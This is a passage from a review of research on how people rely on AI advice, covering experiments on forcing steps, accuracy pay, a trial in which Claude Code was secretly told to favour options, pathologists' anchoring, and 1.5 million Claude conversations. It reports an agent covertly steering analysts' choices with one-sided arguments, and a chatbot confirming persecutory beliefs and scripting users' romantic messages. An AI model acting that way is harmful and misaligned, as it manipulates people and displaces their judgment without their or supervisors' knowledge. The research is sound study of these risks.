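The last column multiplies the success rate people had seen by the 50-cent reward. When the value of a try fell by 20 cents, offers fell by only 6. People were also especially cautious about the best tool. They may have disliked gambling or doubted that they could write instructions as good as those in the examples, so the low offers were not necessarily mistakes.

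Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the average offer, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more. But the average offer does not show whether people had learned which diagrams the tool was likely to get wrong, which would help them tell good output from bad.

Feedback can also increase reliance. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier face-matching study in which people learned after each answer whether they had been right. The more often they saw that the AI was correct, the more they relied on it. Relying on it more is sensible if the AI stays as accurate, but it could leave people less prepared for a rare mistake. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answers, so it is easier to give in training than in everyday work.

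### Paying for accuracy and saying "I don't know"

People who doubt an AI's answer don't always have a better one, so saying "I don't know" may be their best option. Most experiments make them choose an answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult the AI.

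The other three experiments also varied the pay. Some participants had nothing to gain or lose, while others gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no pay for accuracy | AI, no pay for accuracy | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
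| Declined to answer, Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI somewhat more accurate in all three experiments. It also made them decline more often in Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In Studies 2 and 3, where people had to request the advice, payment made them request it less often. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, so seeing it was enough to make people decline less often.

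Under this payment rule, people gain on average by answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, paid participants without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, and lost an average of about half a cent per question. Those with AI answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, and lost an average of 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to decline every question.

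In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When nothing was at stake, their average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it. This helps explain why payment had such a limited effect, since people who are confident in an answer have little reason to decline, even when a mistake would cost them money.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. If AI tools had usually given them good answers before, trusting this one may have been reasonable given what they knew, which is the standard Guo and colleagues would apply. When nothing was at stake, participants also had no financial reason to decline.

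The experiments therefore show that access to AI can make people much too confident, and that money only partly corrects this. They can't show whether money helps people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, because when an AI is nearly always wrong, anything that makes people ignore it will raise their accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, the same payment might lead people to reject good answers, or to check more carefully and reject only the bad ones.

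### Time, goodwill and lasting effects

A forcing step that helps in an experiment may take too long at work. For someone who reviews 100 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each adds 50 minutes. If the AI is right in 95 of those cases, more than 47 of the minutes are spent on correct answers. More time also does not guarantee better judgment. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer added the least time of the three changes but was the only one to improve appropriate reliance.

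People can also refuse to use a system that slows them down. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra steps because their decisions matter so much, while consumers will usually abandon a demanding product. His prediction is plausible, but participants in these experiments could not switch to an easier product, so their ratings are only a rough guide to what customers would do.

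Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time, and if the system chose those cases well, a forcing step would also be a sign that an answer needed checking. Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' internal probabilities contain some of the information needed to choose them. But people might take the absence of a forcing step as a sign that the answer was safe, and miss the mistakes the AI was confident about.

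Researchers also don't know how long the benefits last. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that they have mostly tested these methods within single sessions. Over a few months, someone who must answer before seeing the AI's answer might get better at spotting its mistakes, or might learn to type anything that makes the advice appear. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, then remove the forcing step for some of them to see whether they kept checking.

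## Studies of professionals at work and records of everyday use

Most of the people in experiments on AI advice were online workers or students, who often knew little about the subject and lost a few cents at most by being wrong. Professionals know more and have to answer for their work, but bad advice still misled both the AI-trained physicians and the clinicians who saw image explanations. In those trials, people accepted or rejected an answer, whereas professionals increasingly do longer jobs with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. Some of the choices along the way have no correct answer.

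### An AI agent with a hidden preference

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial from October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin examined choices of this kind. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. The analysts used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the trial.

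The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions the analysts faced, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
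|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms with and without the service | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

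For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying any data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts suspected that the researchers had chosen the agent's views.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The researchers had registered four such comparisons.

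| What the analyst did | Effect of the agent's preference (percentage points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a given option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | <0.001 |
| Made a given final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switched sides after taking a position | +53 | <0.001 |

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. But the agent could affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each of these decisions could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst whom the agent persuades to measure yield per hectare will probably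 recommend extending the service, even if the agent never argues for extending it.

In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure because the 50 analysts were spread across 16 possible combinations of preferences. The agent's preferences were set by independent coin flips, so they often pushed an analyst's estimate in opposite directions. An agent that consistently favoured whatever made the service look good might have influenced the recommendation more.

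### Why the analysts went along

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

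KIberblick compares this to anchoring, but an anchor such as an ID number gives people no reason to move towards it. The agent gave real reasons, all on one side. They were more like the one-sided explanations in experiments with language models, except that here an equally good case for the other side always existed.

The researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial tested neither approach. Asking first might achieve little by itself, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. But these analysts only happened to state a view, and people might find it harder to abandon a considered answer they had written down in advance.

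IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably predict how much the agent influenced someone. The trial had only 50 analysts, all of whom had passed a test of causal inference, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less, and they were new to farming, so they may have had no firm opinion about how a cooperative should measure productivity.

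### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence. People who explain a choice of method usually give their reasons without saying where they first heard them. An analyst who learned the same argument from a textbook would probably not mention the textbook either. The trial provides stronger evidence that a supervisor could not have detected the agent's influence by reading these explanations. The analysts' confidence would not have revealed it either, because those who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations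 as the others.

Professional experience can make people less willing to admit what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings and showed the listings to estate agents and students. The asking price swayed the estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as much as it swayed the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment, as research on the bias blind spot would suggest.

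### Influence without error

None of the options in the analysts' trial was wrong, so following the agent was not over-reliance. Someone who has no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by accepting a suggestion from a colleague or an agent. By the standard Guo and colleagues propose, the analysts may have behaved reasonably.

This can mislead people who read the analysis. A board that receives a signed report may assume that its author weighed the main options. It may also ask several analysts and treat their agreement as evidence. Suppose ten analysts would split evenly between two methods if they worked without an AI agent. If all ten use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86% of the time, eight or nine will choose the same method, and the board will see a consensus that mostly reflects the agent's preference.

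The researchers had instructed the agent in the trial to favour an option, so real agents may be less persuasive. But ordinary agents also favour some options. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no preference, it settled on the same set of five options in 91% of runs.

The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Late registration matters most for borderline results, where a different analysis could change the conclusion, so it gives little reason to doubt an effect of 72 points.

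Turner suggests that analysts should be able to explain how their conclusions would change under the alternatives. For the cooperative, an agent could quickly run all 16 combinations of the four analytical choices and report how many put the benefit above the board's threshold. This would work even if the analyst didn't notice the agent's preference. It would show the effect of any listed choice, but not of one that neither the analyst nor the agent had thought to include.

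### Fewer flaws, or more?

The agent also seems to have prevented mistakes. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

These percentages correspond to about six of 11 analysts and three of 50. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen not to use AI. They might have made more mistakes because they were less skilled at programming or less interested in the task. Only random assignment could show how much of the difference the agent caused.

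A smaller study, in which everyone had an agent, found a different pattern. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals think aloud while they worked on a data-science test that a large American company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

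Both findings could be true. An agent may write better code than an analyst working alone, but an analyst who hands over the whole problem may not notice that the agent has answered the wrong question. Iqbal's comparison isn't randomised either, because people chose how much to delegate, and those who found the test hardest may have delegated the most.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Researchers can usually measure errors in reading medical images against a known answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

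The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

A rate like this can make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and the expert alone would get 14 of those 20 right. If the expert switches from a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI in seven cases, that is 7% of all cases but half of the 14 in which it could have happened. But people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, so some of the experts' right answers would have become wrong even without the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many, and also how much of the overall improvement came from practice, since everyone used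 the AI in the later session.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The likely reason is that people moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had to hurry. Psychologists measure this movement as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If an expert correctly estimates 40% and the AI wrongly estimates 60%, a weight of 0.35 moves the expert's final estimate to 47%, and a weight of 0.45 moves it to 49%, which is further from the truth.

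In a statistical model of the experts' answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, though that label is debatable. They also cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 0.5, and that people usually give it only about 0.3. The experts may therefore have used the AI quite well on average, but they lacked a way to give its bad estimates less weight than its good ones.

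Experts who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided answers relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Agreement with the AI may have made experts more confident, so a pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted reading is weak evidence that the reading is right.

### Experience, skill and too little trust

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. But The Transmitter describes a larger study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the most skilled had the most trouble with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The six best readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it.

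One explanation is that the best readers could find cancers that the software missed, but looked less carefully where it had marked nothing. That would be an omission error, as in the flight simulations. Average readers' results would suffer less, because the software finds cancers they would have overlooked. The top group had only six readers, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it. Still, it shows why studies should measure skill separately from years of practice, and missed problems separately from wrong suggestions.

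Doctors can also give AI too little weight. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners judged the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test. Doctors have long experience of rapid tests, so they may have doubted that the AI was as good. If the AI was as good, a warning about automation bias would have been the wrong remedy.

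### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In all these studies, researchers chose the cases and knew that participants would see the AI's advice. Records of ordinary use avoid that problem but have others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using a tool designed to protect users' privacy. The two lead researchers work for Anthropic.

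They looked for "situational disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, which ran to 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them. Users appeared to send these messages almost unchanged.

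Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. At a rate of one in 1,000, a service with ten million conversations a day would still have 10,000 severe cases a day.

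Small classification errors matter when events are this rare. Suppose five in every 10,000 conversations are severe, and an automatic rater flags all five but also wrongly flags five ordinary ones. The reported rate will be one in 1,000, twice the true rate. Missing severe cases would lower the reported rate.

These figures measure disempowerment, not how often people over-rely on AI. A user who copies a wrong date from a chatbot has over-relied on it, but is hardly a severe case of disempowerment. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to forgive a friend may have given up an important judgment even though no answer was wrong. To calculate how often people accept wrong answers, researchers would also need to know which answers in these records were wrong.

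The records also rarely show what happened next. When a user stops typing, they may have believed the answer, rejected it or gone to check it somewhere else. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They found some cases of actual harm, such as users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. One of them said "it wasn't me". But users who return to the same conversation to describe the consequences are probably unusual, so these cases can't show how common the harm is.

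Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users chose to rate. Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to other conversations. They may like having their beliefs confirmed, or they may want someone else to decide. Either way, a company that trained its chatbot to maximise ratings would risk encouraging such cases.

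### Comparison with the online experiments

In both the studies of professionals and the online experiments, people's own accounts revealed little about what had influenced them. Analysts' confidence, sense of ownership and written justifications did not show which of them had followed the agent. In both kinds of study, knowledge helped mainly when people could use it to check the answer. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but when an analyst has two defensible methods, looking at them again doesn't settle which to use.

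The analysts in the trial changed their minds more readily than people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. In those datasets, people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right. The analysts switched in 60% of cases, even though their task had no right answer. An opinion about a matter of judgment is probably easier to give up than an answer that seems correct. The analysts' agent could also reply to objections, and people may defer more to a system that has just written working code for them. The trial did not test these explanations separately.

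It is also unclear how much being responsible for a decision changes these results. The farming cooperative was fictional, and the pathologists' estimates affected no patient's treatment. The people talking to Claude faced real consequences, but mostly as private individuals with no employer or client to answer to. Hospitals could provide some of the missing evidence, because radiologists are responsible for real patients and a later biopsy often shows whether they read a scan correctly. If a hospital recorded each radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the AI's, it could count how often the AI had corrected a mistake and how often it had caused one.
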